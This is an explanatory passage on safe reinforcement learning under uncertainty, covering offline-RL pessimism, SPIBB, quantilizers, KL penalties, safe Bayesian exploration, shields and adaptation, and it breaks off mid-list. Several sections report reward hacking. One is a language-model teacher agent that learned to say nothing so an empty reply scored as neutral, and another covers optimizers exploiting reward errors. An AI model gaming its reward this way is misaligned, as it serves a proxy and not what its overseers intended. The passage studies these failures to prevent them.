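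### Why the best-looking action disappoints

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from fixed records. In its example, one action always earns 0.5. Each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.25.

Suppose the records contain 991 uses of the first action and one use of each of nine others. The chance that at least one of the nine earned 1 is 1 − 0.75⁹, or about 92%. If one did, the agent expects to earn 1 from that action but gets 0.25 on average. More records of the first action would not correct this error.

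An agent also tends to overestimate the value of its choice when it picks the highest of many rough estimates. If several actions have the same true value and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the highest of ten estimates is too high by about 1.5σ on average, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5σ. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard upper limit on this average error for *K* actions, which is σ√(2 ln *K*). Errors are largest for actions with little data, so choosing the highest estimate favours those actions. In a sequence of decisions, the estimated value of an early action includes the estimated value of the best later one, so overestimates of later actions also inflate the estimates for earlier ones.

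### Keeping the old behaviour where data are thin

One way to limit the damage is to change the trained policy only where there are enough records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) does this with a method called SPIBB. If the records contain an action in a given state fewer than a set number of times, the new policy takes that action there with the same probability as the old policy. It gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.

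In this invented example, the coffee robot has 100 records of reaching for a mug behind a vase, and the threshold is 10:

| Action | Times seen | Estimated value | Old policy | Highest estimate | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the vase | 55 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right of the vase | 35 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Over the vase | 6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
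| Push the vase aside | 4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

Suppose the true value of reaching over the vase is −1 and the other estimates are correct. Choosing the action with the highest estimate then earns −1 on average, while the old policy earns 0.468 and SPIBB earns 0.578. SPIBB and the old policy take the two rare actions equally often, so SPIBB's advantage of 0.11 doesn't depend on the true values of those actions.

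The relaxed version may take a rare action less often than the old policy did, but never more often. It did better than the strict version in most of Laroche and colleagues' tests, but it has no guarantee, since an action that looks bad after four tries may be good. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the sharp threshold with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows, and reports better safety and average performance.

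SPIBB helps little in a completely unfamiliar situation. All the counts there are zero, so the agent keeps its old behaviour, whether or not it makes sense.

Strict SPIBB guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy will not fall short of the old one by more than a specified amount. The guarantee requires a finite number of states. It also assumes stable cues, because the records must come from the environment in which the agent will work. It doesn't need smoothness, because each pair of state and action has its own count, or recoverability, because the return already includes lasting losses. But it needs a lot of data. In an environment with 25 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.95, limiting the shortfall to a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% confidence would take a threshold in the millions. The experiments mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20.

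One of these experiments used a grid with 25 squares, where the agent moved in its chosen direction 75% of the time. The old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers generated datasets and trained policies on them 100,000 times. Choosing the actions with the highest estimates beat the old policy on average, but the worst 1% of runs were very bad, sometimes even with large datasets, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice. Relaxed SPIBB scored higher than the old policy even in its worst 1% of runs.

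In randomly generated environments where the old policy was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods avoided doing much worse than that policy in their worst runs. Where the old policy was little better than random, choosing the action with the highest estimate was safer and did better on average, and SPIBB was too cautious with small datasets.

In a simulated helicopter task, position and speed varied continuously, so the researchers could not count exact repeats of a situation. They counted similar past situations instead and gave closer ones more weight, which assumes that similar situations have similar outcomes. A standard deep-learning method made the old policy worse on average, while SPIBB improved it. SPIBB still improved the policy when random noise made it hard to aim for the goal at all. The recorded flights were equally noisy, so the agent faced more randomness but no distribution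 shift.

### Pessimistic estimates

Another approach is to lower each estimate according to how uncertain it is. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

r̂(a) − √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N(a)) )

where *r̂*(*a*) is the average recorded reward, *N*(*a*) is the number of records of the action, *K* is the number of actions and δ is the accepted chance that some estimate is still too high. In the example with ten actions, let δ be 0.001. The reliable action's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.43. The estimate for an action that earned 1 on its only try falls to −1.2, so the agent makes the right choice.

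How well this works depends on whether the records cover the actions of a good policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by *C**, the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action in a state and how often the records do. For a single decision with *N* records, the expected shortfall is of the order of

√(C*/N)

If the best action makes up 5% of 10,000 records, *C** is 20 and the formula gives about 0.045. If nobody ever tried the best action, *C** is infinite and the formula gives no guarantee. With pessimism, the agent can still do nearly as well as the best action that the records cover.

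Plain imitation, which copies the most common action, finds the best action even more reliably than pessimism does if that action makes up more than half the records, but it can fail completely if the best action makes up less than half.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, extended the comparison to long tasks. When the records come from a perfect expert and the agent will face the same starting positions, pessimistic learning has no advantage. Neither method has any information about states the expert never visited. The researchers identified three conditions that favour pessimism:

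- The starting positions change between the records and use.
- Only a few states are critical, meaning that few actions there are good enough.
- The records come from an imperfect demonstrator whose mistakes cover more of the states that matter.

A robot crossing a wide hall can take many routes, but at a narrow doorway it must steer precisely. An agent with reward information can quickly learn which actions are good enough in the hall, whereas an imitator tries to copy one particular route. A path along a cliff has no stretch like the hall, because every wrong step is fatal. The second condition is therefore close to recoverability.

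The third condition has the strongest experimental support. A clumsy demonstrator's records may include recoveries from mistakes that an expert's records lack. In theory, the shortfall of a pessimistic learner trained on such records can grow with the square root of the task's length, while an imitator's grows in proportion to the length even when it learns from an expert. This table gives success rates on simulated robot tasks, with equally large sets of expert and noisy records. The pessimistic method is conservative Q-learning.

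| Task | Imitation, expert records | Pessimistic, expert records | Pessimistic, noisy records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The results depended on careful tuning. Before tuning, the pessimistic method did worse than imitation on two of the three tasks with expert records. In one large maze, imitating an expert succeeded 4.8% of the time, while the pessimistic method never succeeded, even after tuning.

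These bounds assume that the rules of the environment stay the same, although the starting positions may change. They do not assume smoothness, but using a neural network to estimate values in new states relies on some form of it.

The recent paper *From Curiosity to Caution* applies pessimism to errors in the reward itself, in systems that draw several answers from a model and return the one with the highest score. If the true quality of the answers is normally distributed, even a perfect judge gains only about one standard deviation by choosing from 100 answers instead of ten. Drawing more answers also gives an imperfect judge more chances to pick a bad one with an inflated score.

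*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards when several value networks disagree or when human raters do. It assumes that the error in the reward is never larger than this disagreement indicates. That assumption would fail in CoinRun if every network had learned to value going right.

### Sampling from what a trusted policy might do

When the reward measures the wrong thing, more data do not remove the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question:

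| Answer | Probability under the original model | True acceptability | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The measured reward correctly ranks A above B, so it looks useful on the answers the model usually gives. But an agent that maximizes it will always choose C, the worst of the three.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers to limit this kind of failure. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) includes her example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted policy might take by measured reward, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of these at random in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities.

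No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted policy *p*. For any cost *c*(*a*) that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

E_quantilizer[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_p[c]

At *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 100 times the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. If the trusted policy breaks the vase 5% of the time, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no guarantee.

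The bound holds without smoothness, stable cues or recoverability, but the trusted policy must have low expected harm in the agent's current situation. This is uncertain when the situation is new to the policy. The quantilizer must also choose whole plans, because if it makes three separate decisions at *q* = 0.01, a harmful sequence can become up to a million times as likely as under the trusted policy.

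The guarantee also covers only harms that the reward leaves out. *when to use quantilization* points out that the original theory assumes the missing part of the reward is never positive. If the trusted policy does good that the reward doesn't measure, selecting actions by that reward may lose it. The post defends a related assumption by arguing that teachers may forget some possible failures when they write a reward, but are unlikely to omit mistakes they often make themselves.

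### Penalizing divergence

Developers of language models usually limit change with a penalty instead. Training starts from a reference policy π₀ and maximizes

E_π[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *R* is the measured reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_a π(a) ln( π(a) / π₀(a) )

The divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It becomes infinite if the new policy takes an action that the reference policy would never take. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each original probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

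Applied to the three answers above, the two methods give these results:

| Method | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
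| Penalty, β = 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Moderate optimization improves the answers, but stronger optimization makes them worse than no optimization would. A designer who can't measure true acceptability will have trouble finding the right strength.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether even a strict divergence penalty can fail. They modelled the measured reward as true utility plus an error. The answer depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

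Suppose the probability of an error above *t* is 1/*t*² under the reference policy. A new policy could produce errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, instead of one in a million, and otherwise behave normally. This would raise the average measured reward by at least 10, with a divergence of only about 0.08 nats. If the policy instead produced errors above a million in one case in 100,000, the gain would again be at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The policy can therefore earn a very high measured reward while its true utility stays about the same.

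With an exponential tail, where an error above *t* has probability e^−t, making errors exceed 1,000 in 1% of cases would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without limit if utility has no upper limit, utility and error are independent, and both have light tails. They doubt that utility and error are independent in practice.

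The researchers tested two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A direct search found high-scoring text, but that text was extremely improbable. Using the best example in 1% of cases would have caused a divergence of more than 13 nats for a gain of about 0.02. The models were fairly small, and the researchers warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. A designer can rule out this failure by capping the reward.

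### Why the penalty weakens in new situations

A second problem remains even with a capped reward, because the reference policy is usually an imitation of the people it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person imitated. Suppose the owner would never push the vase off the worktop, but the imitator gives this a 0.5% chance because it has never seen a vase. A new policy that also pushes the vase 0.5% of the time has no divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the owner.

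Their main theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every possible program for predicting the demonstrator and initially gives shorter programs more weight. Any of these programs can be modified by adding an instruction to start maximizing reward after some event that has never happened. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the modified program starts with 2^−Δ times the weight of the original. The two make identical predictions until the event occurs, so data from before the event cannot change this ratio.

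The imitator must therefore give the switch some probability. If the instruction were 20 bits long, which is unrealistically short, that probability would be about one in a million. The agent could then make the switch certain, and its total divergence from the imitator would be about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it acted afterwards. More training data would help only by making simple new events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that they become rarer extremely slowly.

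The researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an openly available language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies sounded. They limited the agent's total divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because the student then often said nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5.

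Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the model itself predicted more silence. A budget of 10 nats can make an event certain when its original probability was one in 22,000. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, so a small average divergence per word gives little assurance that the agent will behave like the original model. Another language model rated the original teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. The experiment supports the idea that optimization can amplify simple behaviour that a demonstrator would rarely show, but it doesn't test the theorem's claim about unprecedented events.

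The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator. Suppose one model predicts that the owner always goes around the vase, and another predicts that the owner goes around it 70% of the time and pushes it 30% of the time. The pessimistic imitator would go around the vase 70% of the time, never push it, and ask for help the remaining 30% of the time. An ordinary imitator that weighted both models equally would push it 15% of the time, and an optimizer could amplify that probability.

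If the plausible models include the true demonstrator, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit applied to the demonstrator directly. This requires neither smoothness nor recoverability, and the probability of asking the demonstrator for help eventually falls to zero. But the demonstrator must be available to help, and nobody can yet compute the imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

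### Learning when to plan

An agent with a model of its environment can plan an action by simulating its consequences. Planning takes time, which is wasted when the trained action is good enough. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a rule for deciding when planning is worth the delay.

Their agent had a reactive policy, made of four networks trained by imitation to solve half of 20 tasks, and a planner that could handle all 20. At each decision, the switching rule could take one reactive action or carry out a short, medium or long plan. Every action took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit per planned step. The rule's inputs were the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and the previous choice, along with recent values of all three. The rule did not take the environment itself as input, because it would then have had the same problem with unfamiliar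 states as the reactive policy.

The researchers tested the rule in five simulated environments. This table gives the average total time, so lower is better:

| Environment | Switching rule | Always react | Best fixed plan length | Share of reactive choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
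| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Navigation among obstacles | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

The rule beat every fixed strategy, though only slightly in the door and navigation tasks. It helped a great deal in box-pushing, where a wrong push can make the task impossible. Removing the uncertainty score raised its average time there from 24.3 to 73.9, and removing the recent history raised it to 110.7. Removing the history made no clear difference in the maze.

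The agent planned less when a small amount of random noise in its actions made the environment less predictable. Across all environments, the share of reactive choices rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. The agent carried out each plan without checking it along the way, so errors accumulated. With more noise, it used slightly more short and medium plans again, because the reactive policy still couldn't handle half the tasks.

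In another experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions, which were initially better than its own. As this training reduced its uncertainty, the switching rule stopped triggering the planner, and the agent relied entirely on the reactive policy.

These tasks were unfamiliar only to the reactive policy. The switching rule appears to have been trained on the same 20 tasks, so it could have learned what high uncertainty meant in them. The planner also had a perfect model of every environment, which a robot in a new kitchen would not have. With a learned model, the planner would choose the highest of many uncertain estimates, which might be the one with the largest error.

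## Exploring and adapting after deployment

A robot that plans with a wrong model of a kitchen needs new information, and if there is nobody to ask, it has to get it by acting. Plaut observes that an agent can often reduce its uncertainty before a crucial decision. But a trial such as nudging a vase is also risky, so researchers who study safe exploration look for trials that the agent can justify from what it already knows.

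### Growing a region of safe trials

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced the best-known method, SafeOpt, in 2015. It searches for the best setting of a system, such as the speed and grip force of a robot arm, while trying never to test an unsafe one. A setting is safe if its safety value, which is unknown in advance, is at least *h*. The designer supplies a few safe settings to start from. As *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains, the algorithm then keeps adding settings that must also be safe if safety changes smoothly, until it can add no more.

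A new setting *x′* counts as safe if some setting *x* in the safe set satisfies the following rule, which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) set out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*:

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

Here ℓ(*x*) is a cautious estimate of the safety of *x*, *d* is the distance between the two settings, and *L* is the most that safety can change per unit of distance. If a tested setting clears the limit by 0.5 and *L* is 2, every setting within 0.25 is safe to try. If the robot then tests a setting exactly 0.25 away and it clears the limit by 0.4, the safe region extends another 0.2 in that direction, to 0.45 from the start. If the new setting just meets the limit, the region stops there.

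Measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The cautious estimate is

ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x)

where β sets the degree of caution. With an estimate 0.7 above the limit, a σ of 0.1 and a β of 2, the setting clears the limit by 0.5.

SafeOpt tests the setting with the most uncertain outcome among those that might be the best or whose results might enlarge the safe set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extended the method to several safety limits at once, for tuning robot controllers. Liaw and Plaut's agent accepts less familiar situations as its deployment gets longer, whereas SafeOpt accepts new settings only when test results support them.

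The region may grow very slowly. If *L* were 20 instead of 2, a margin of 0.5 would justify a step of only 0.025. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that a worst-case value of *L* is typically so large that it prevents expansion. SafeOpt also cannot reach safe settings on the far side of an unsafe gap, because it can move only through safe steps. According to *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a poor starting set and a conservative choice of β can keep the search inside its first region permanently.

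### How safe the trials are in practice

SafeOpt's guarantee requires a β large enough for its bounds to hold at every setting and every step at once. Two standard deviations are not enough, because they cover about 95% of cases only at a single point. The theory gives a formula for a suitable β, but the formula depends on a measure of the unknown safety function's complexity, which designers rarely know.

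*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) finds that most practical applications instead use a constant such as 2 or 3. It also cites safety violations caused by wrong Gaussian process settings.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this shortcut on 100 smooth functions they generated. They drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each function and checked whether the bounds with β = 2 contained the whole function. On average, the bounds failed in about 27% of datasets, but the rate varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, and 2,862 runs tested at least one unsafe setting. This was a fairly easy case, because the Gaussian process had the right form and SafeOpt had a valid value of *L*.

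A correct β can be too cautious to be useful. The test functions had a complexity of 10 by the theory's measure, so β had to be at least 10. In the example above, an estimate of 0.7 with a σ of 0.1 would then have a cautious value of −0.3, and no new setting would qualify until further measurements reduced σ.

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends on *L* rather than on the complexity measure. Engineers may well find *L* easier to judge, since it has a physical meaning. But they can't safely estimate it by experiment, because the experiments would have to be safe already.

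*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), a recent successor to SafeOpt, proves safety for each iteration. Small risks add up over many tests, so a designer needs to know whether a stated probability of safety applies to a single test or to the whole search.

### When the environment changes

SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set. Suppose a tested setting clears the limit by 0.5, and a spill then makes the worktop slippery, lowering the safety of every setting by 0.6. The tested setting now falls short by 0.1, and a setting 0.25 away could fall short by 0.6. SafeOpt still counts both as safe, so one abrupt change has broken its guarantee even though safety is still a smooth function of the setting.

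In *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to gradual change. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, assumes a limit on how much safety can change per time step and subtracts it from the margin. If the limit is 0.1, a margin of 0.5 justifies a step of (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2 instead of 0.25. Without new measurements, the permitted step shrinks by another 0.05 each time step, until the old measurement no longer justifies any step. A sudden drop of 0.6 would exceed the assumed limit and break the guarantee.

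In a simulated gas-compressor station with changing demand, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe decisions than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total regret was 74.9% higher. In a simpler test, where the safe region moved back and forth, TVSafeOpt was safer and also had 77.3% less regret. Caution therefore doesn't always lower performance, though it did in the more realistic test.

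If no setting passes the test, TVSafeOpt ends the search. The system then needs a fallback from outside the algorithm.

### Being able to return

SafeOpt can test one setting and then switch to any other in the safe set, but a mobile robot has to travel between places and can't always return. For example, every spot in a crater might be safe for a rover to stand on, yet the rover might still be unable to climb out.

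Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, based their definition of safety on this problem. An exploring policy is δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get home with a probability of at least δ:

there is a return policy π_r such that E_β E_{π_o}[ P(reach home from S_T under π_r) ] ≥ δ

Here π_o is the exploring policy, *S_T* is the agent's state when it is recalled, and the outer average, E_β, is over the agent's beliefs about how the world works. At δ = 1, the rule allows the agent to visit only states from which it is certain it can return.

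The same return policy must work without the agent knowing which world it is in. Suppose a room has two doors, and one leads back while the other leads into a pit. There is a way back in both possible worlds, but a robot that doesn't know which door is safe shouldn't enter the room.

Averaging the possible worlds into one model also fails. If a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, the agent has a 50% chance of getting back, however many times it tries. In the averaged model, each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, so the chance of getting back within ten attempts is 99.9%.

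Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check. They tested it with a simulated rover on terrain data from Mars. The simulation covered an area of 2 km by 1 km, and the rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Asking for help would have been slow, because they put the signal delay from Earth at 16.6 minutes. The table shows how much each policy reduced uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

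| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover learned least when it explored without restriction, because it soon got stuck in a crater. Requiring it to be able to return more than doubled what it learned, even at the strictest level. It learned most when the requirement allowed up to a 30% chance of being stranded, a risk few space agencies would tolerate. When the researchers used the average model to require a 98% chance of being able to return, the rover did as badly as with no requirement.

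The rover could apply the rule only because it saw slopes before driving down them. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that the agent must be able to learn about places before it visits them. In Heaven or Hell the agent can't do this, so the rule would forbid both actions. Recoverable exploration therefore requires advance information about a place as well as a way back from it.

### Combining smoothness with a way back

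Later methods combined the two ideas. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes SafeMDP, which visits a state only if it looks safe and the agent can both reach it safely and return to its earlier safe set. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends this approach to machines with continuous, non-linear dynamics.

These methods work less well when movements have random results. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, therefore require both the robot's target and every place it might plausibly end up to be safe. They compared their method, S.S. Explorer, with an earlier one that plans as if each movement will go as intended. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal without exceeding the safety limit.

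| Simulated task | Method | Runs that succeeded | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | S.S. Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Ground robot, continuous positions | Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | S.S. Explorer, less cautious when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Robot arm pushing past objects | Earlier method | 36.4% | 50.9% |
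| | S.S. Explorer, less assumed randomness | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | S.S. Explorer, more assumed randomness | 76.4% | 0% |

In the grid task, the robot moved in the intended direction only 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally, yet S.S. Explorer reached the goal in all 80 runs. The environment was highly random, but the robot knew the probabilities, and the danger varied smoothly enough that measuring it in one place helped predict it in the next.

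Caution reduced the success rate in the continuous task. The standard version neither succeeded nor caused a violation in about 23% of runs, often because it ran out of places it classed as safe. Letting it lower β whenever it got stuck added about 18 successes and about three violations per 100 runs. The change is worthwhile if a violation is less than about six times as bad as a failure to reach the goal. That may be true if a violation means a scratched wheel, but not if it means losing the rover in a crater.

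In the object task, the arm had to push past containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance, and tipping one too far counted as a violation. There were no violations in 55 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The researchers also tried the method on a real arm with weighted crisp tubes in two layouts. The arm reached the goal both times, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked the tubes over. With several movable objects, the method can no longer guarantee a way back, because pushing one aside may block the route.

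Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining violations and failures in the continuous task to poor Gaussian process settings. The method needs some prior knowledge of how quickly danger changes with distance, and a robot may lack this in an unfamiliar place.

### Limits on average harm and limits on actions

Most reinforcement learning uses neither safe sets nor return policies. A common alternative is constrained reinforcement learning, which adds a cost to the usual reward and looks for a policy that maximizes

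E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

If breaking an object has a cost of 1 and *d* is 0.05, the agent is allowed to break an object in one run out of 20. Such a limit suits harms that people can repair and pay for, such as broken mugs. Shinde and colleagues note that such methods aim for a safe final policy and do not guarantee safety during learning.

An average limit also gives weak protection in unfamiliar situations. If such situations make up 2% of runs, the agent could break something in every one of them and still stay within a 5% limit. A designer who cares about rare situations would have to set a separate limit for them, which requires recognizing them in advance.

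A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the agent takes it. It uses a model to predict how dangerous the action is, and substitutes another action if the danger is too high. The shield can stop a dangerous action before the agent has learned to avoid it, but only if the model predicts the danger correctly. For example, if the model doesn't account for a slippery floor, the shield can approve a movement that makes the agent fall.

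Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, compared a shield with a penalty on reward in a driving simulation. The car had to merge into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness kept switching abruptly. A network estimated the current traffic conditions from recent events and forecast how far they would shift. The system divided the forecast shift by the largest shift from which the car had usually recovered during training. If this ratio ρ exceeded 1, it lowered the highest acceptable danger:

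τ = τ₀ − λ · max(0, ρ − 1)

The threshold falls to 0.15 when τ₀ is 0.2, λ is 0.1 and ρ is 1.5. The shield would then block an action with a predicted danger of 0.18, which it would normally allow. It would instead pick the least dangerous acceptable action, or a conservative fallback if none is acceptable. The penalty version let the car choose any action but lowered the reward for dangerous ones.

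Across ten training runs per method, the approach reduced violations mainly in the short periods around each change. The shield was more conservative about the worst moments, while the penalty further reduced violations around the changes. The two can be combined because the penalty affects what the agent learns, while the shield affects its current actions.

The forecast's contribution is less clear. In the main setting, the traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every time step, so current conditions were probably a poor guide to conditions several steps later. Some of the benefit may have come from general caution in changeable traffic rather than anticipating a particular change.

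### Not knowing which environment this is

Safe exploration limits what an agent may try. Researchers also study what an agent should do after an attempt fails. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training leaves an agent uncertain which environment it is in, even if it can see everything around it. The best policy under that uncertainty can differ from the best policy for any one of the possible environments.

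They illustrate this with a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and names it. Each wrong guess loses a point, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to a fixed number of times. In training, the agent can learn the right label for every picture, so its best policy is to give that label at once. It has no reason to learn what to do after a mistake, because it no longer makes any.

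With a new picture, it may be unsure. Suppose the training data support a 50% chance that the item is a shirt, 30% that it is a coat and 20% that it is a dress, and the agent has 20 guesses. These invented figures give the following results:

| Policy | Chance of ever being right | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | 50% | 10 |
| Guess at random each time, using the three probabilities | 99.7% | 2.0 |
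| Say "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 100% | 0.7 |

The agent that always guesses "shirt" gets the worst result, even though "shirt" is the most probable answer. Its first guess is sensible, but it keeps repeating that guess despite evidence that it was wrong. Random guessing does far better, even though it doesn't remember earlier guesses. The best policy remembers which guesses were wrong and tries a different one.

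Ghosh and colleagues call the underlying problem an epistemic POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. Here the hidden part is which environment the agent is in, and it is hidden only because the agent has had too little training to work it out. To approximate a good policy, the researchers train several policies on different subsets of the training environments and link them, so that the combined policy allows for more than one answer where the training data leave the answer uncertain.

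The argument applies to the CoinRun agent that waits at the far wall. If the agent gave some probability to "get the coin" as well as "go to the wall", reaching the wall without finishing the level would be strong evidence that the goal was to get the coin, and the agent could turn back.

Changing course helps only if the agent notices that its attempt failed and the right answer is among those it considers. The picture must also stay the same between guesses, because eliminating "shirt" is useless if the next picture shows a different item. Most importantly, the agent must be able to try again after a mistake. Departing from "shirt" helps an agent with 20 attempts but would harm an agent with only one, because "shirt" would be right 50% of the time and random guessing only 38%.

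### Robots that infer new dynamics

A robot can use the same idea without guessing explicitly. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation, 2021) describes a four-legged robot trained entirely in simulation, with varied friction, loads and terrain. One network controlled the legs. A second network inferred the hidden conditions from the robot's recent movements and passed a summary to the first. If a leg slipped more than expected, the summary changed and the robot's gait changed with it, while both networks' weights stayed the same.

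In trials on real ground, the robot never failed on sand, mud or tall grass. It succeeded in 70% of trials on steps along a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. Its training had included no stairs or sinking ground, so these places were partly unlike its training environments, though their effects on the legs may have resembled those of the rough and slippery ground in the simulation. In comparison tests, the robot generally did worse with the adaptation network switched off. With this method, the robot changes how it walks once it has evidence about the ground, whereas robust training looks for one way of walking that is good enough everywhere.

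The car in Tomashevskiy's simulation also inferred the current traffic conditions from recent events, but it was trained and tested on the same set of conditions. The experiment is therefore evidence about sudden switches between familiar conditions, not about new kinds of traffic.

Tomashevskiy's central point is that an agent may adapt too slowly and crash before it has finished. Suppose a robot needs 50 steps to adapt to a new floor and has a 1% risk of falling on each of them. It has about a 39% chance of falling before it has adapted. If the floor changes every 40 steps, the robot never catches up, and adapting may be no better than using one cautious gait throughout. An environment can therefore change too fast for an agent to use its cues, even if they are always informative.

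### Adapting through a person's feedback

When the intended goal has changed, a robot may learn nothing about the new goal from its own movements. A person can supply the missing information, but one demonstration doesn't show which details matter. If the owner shows a robot how to fetch a glass mug, the robot can't tell whether the mug has to be glass.

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, use the demonstration to produce a question. Suppose a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes while fetching a glass one:

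1. The user demonstrates the right behaviour once.
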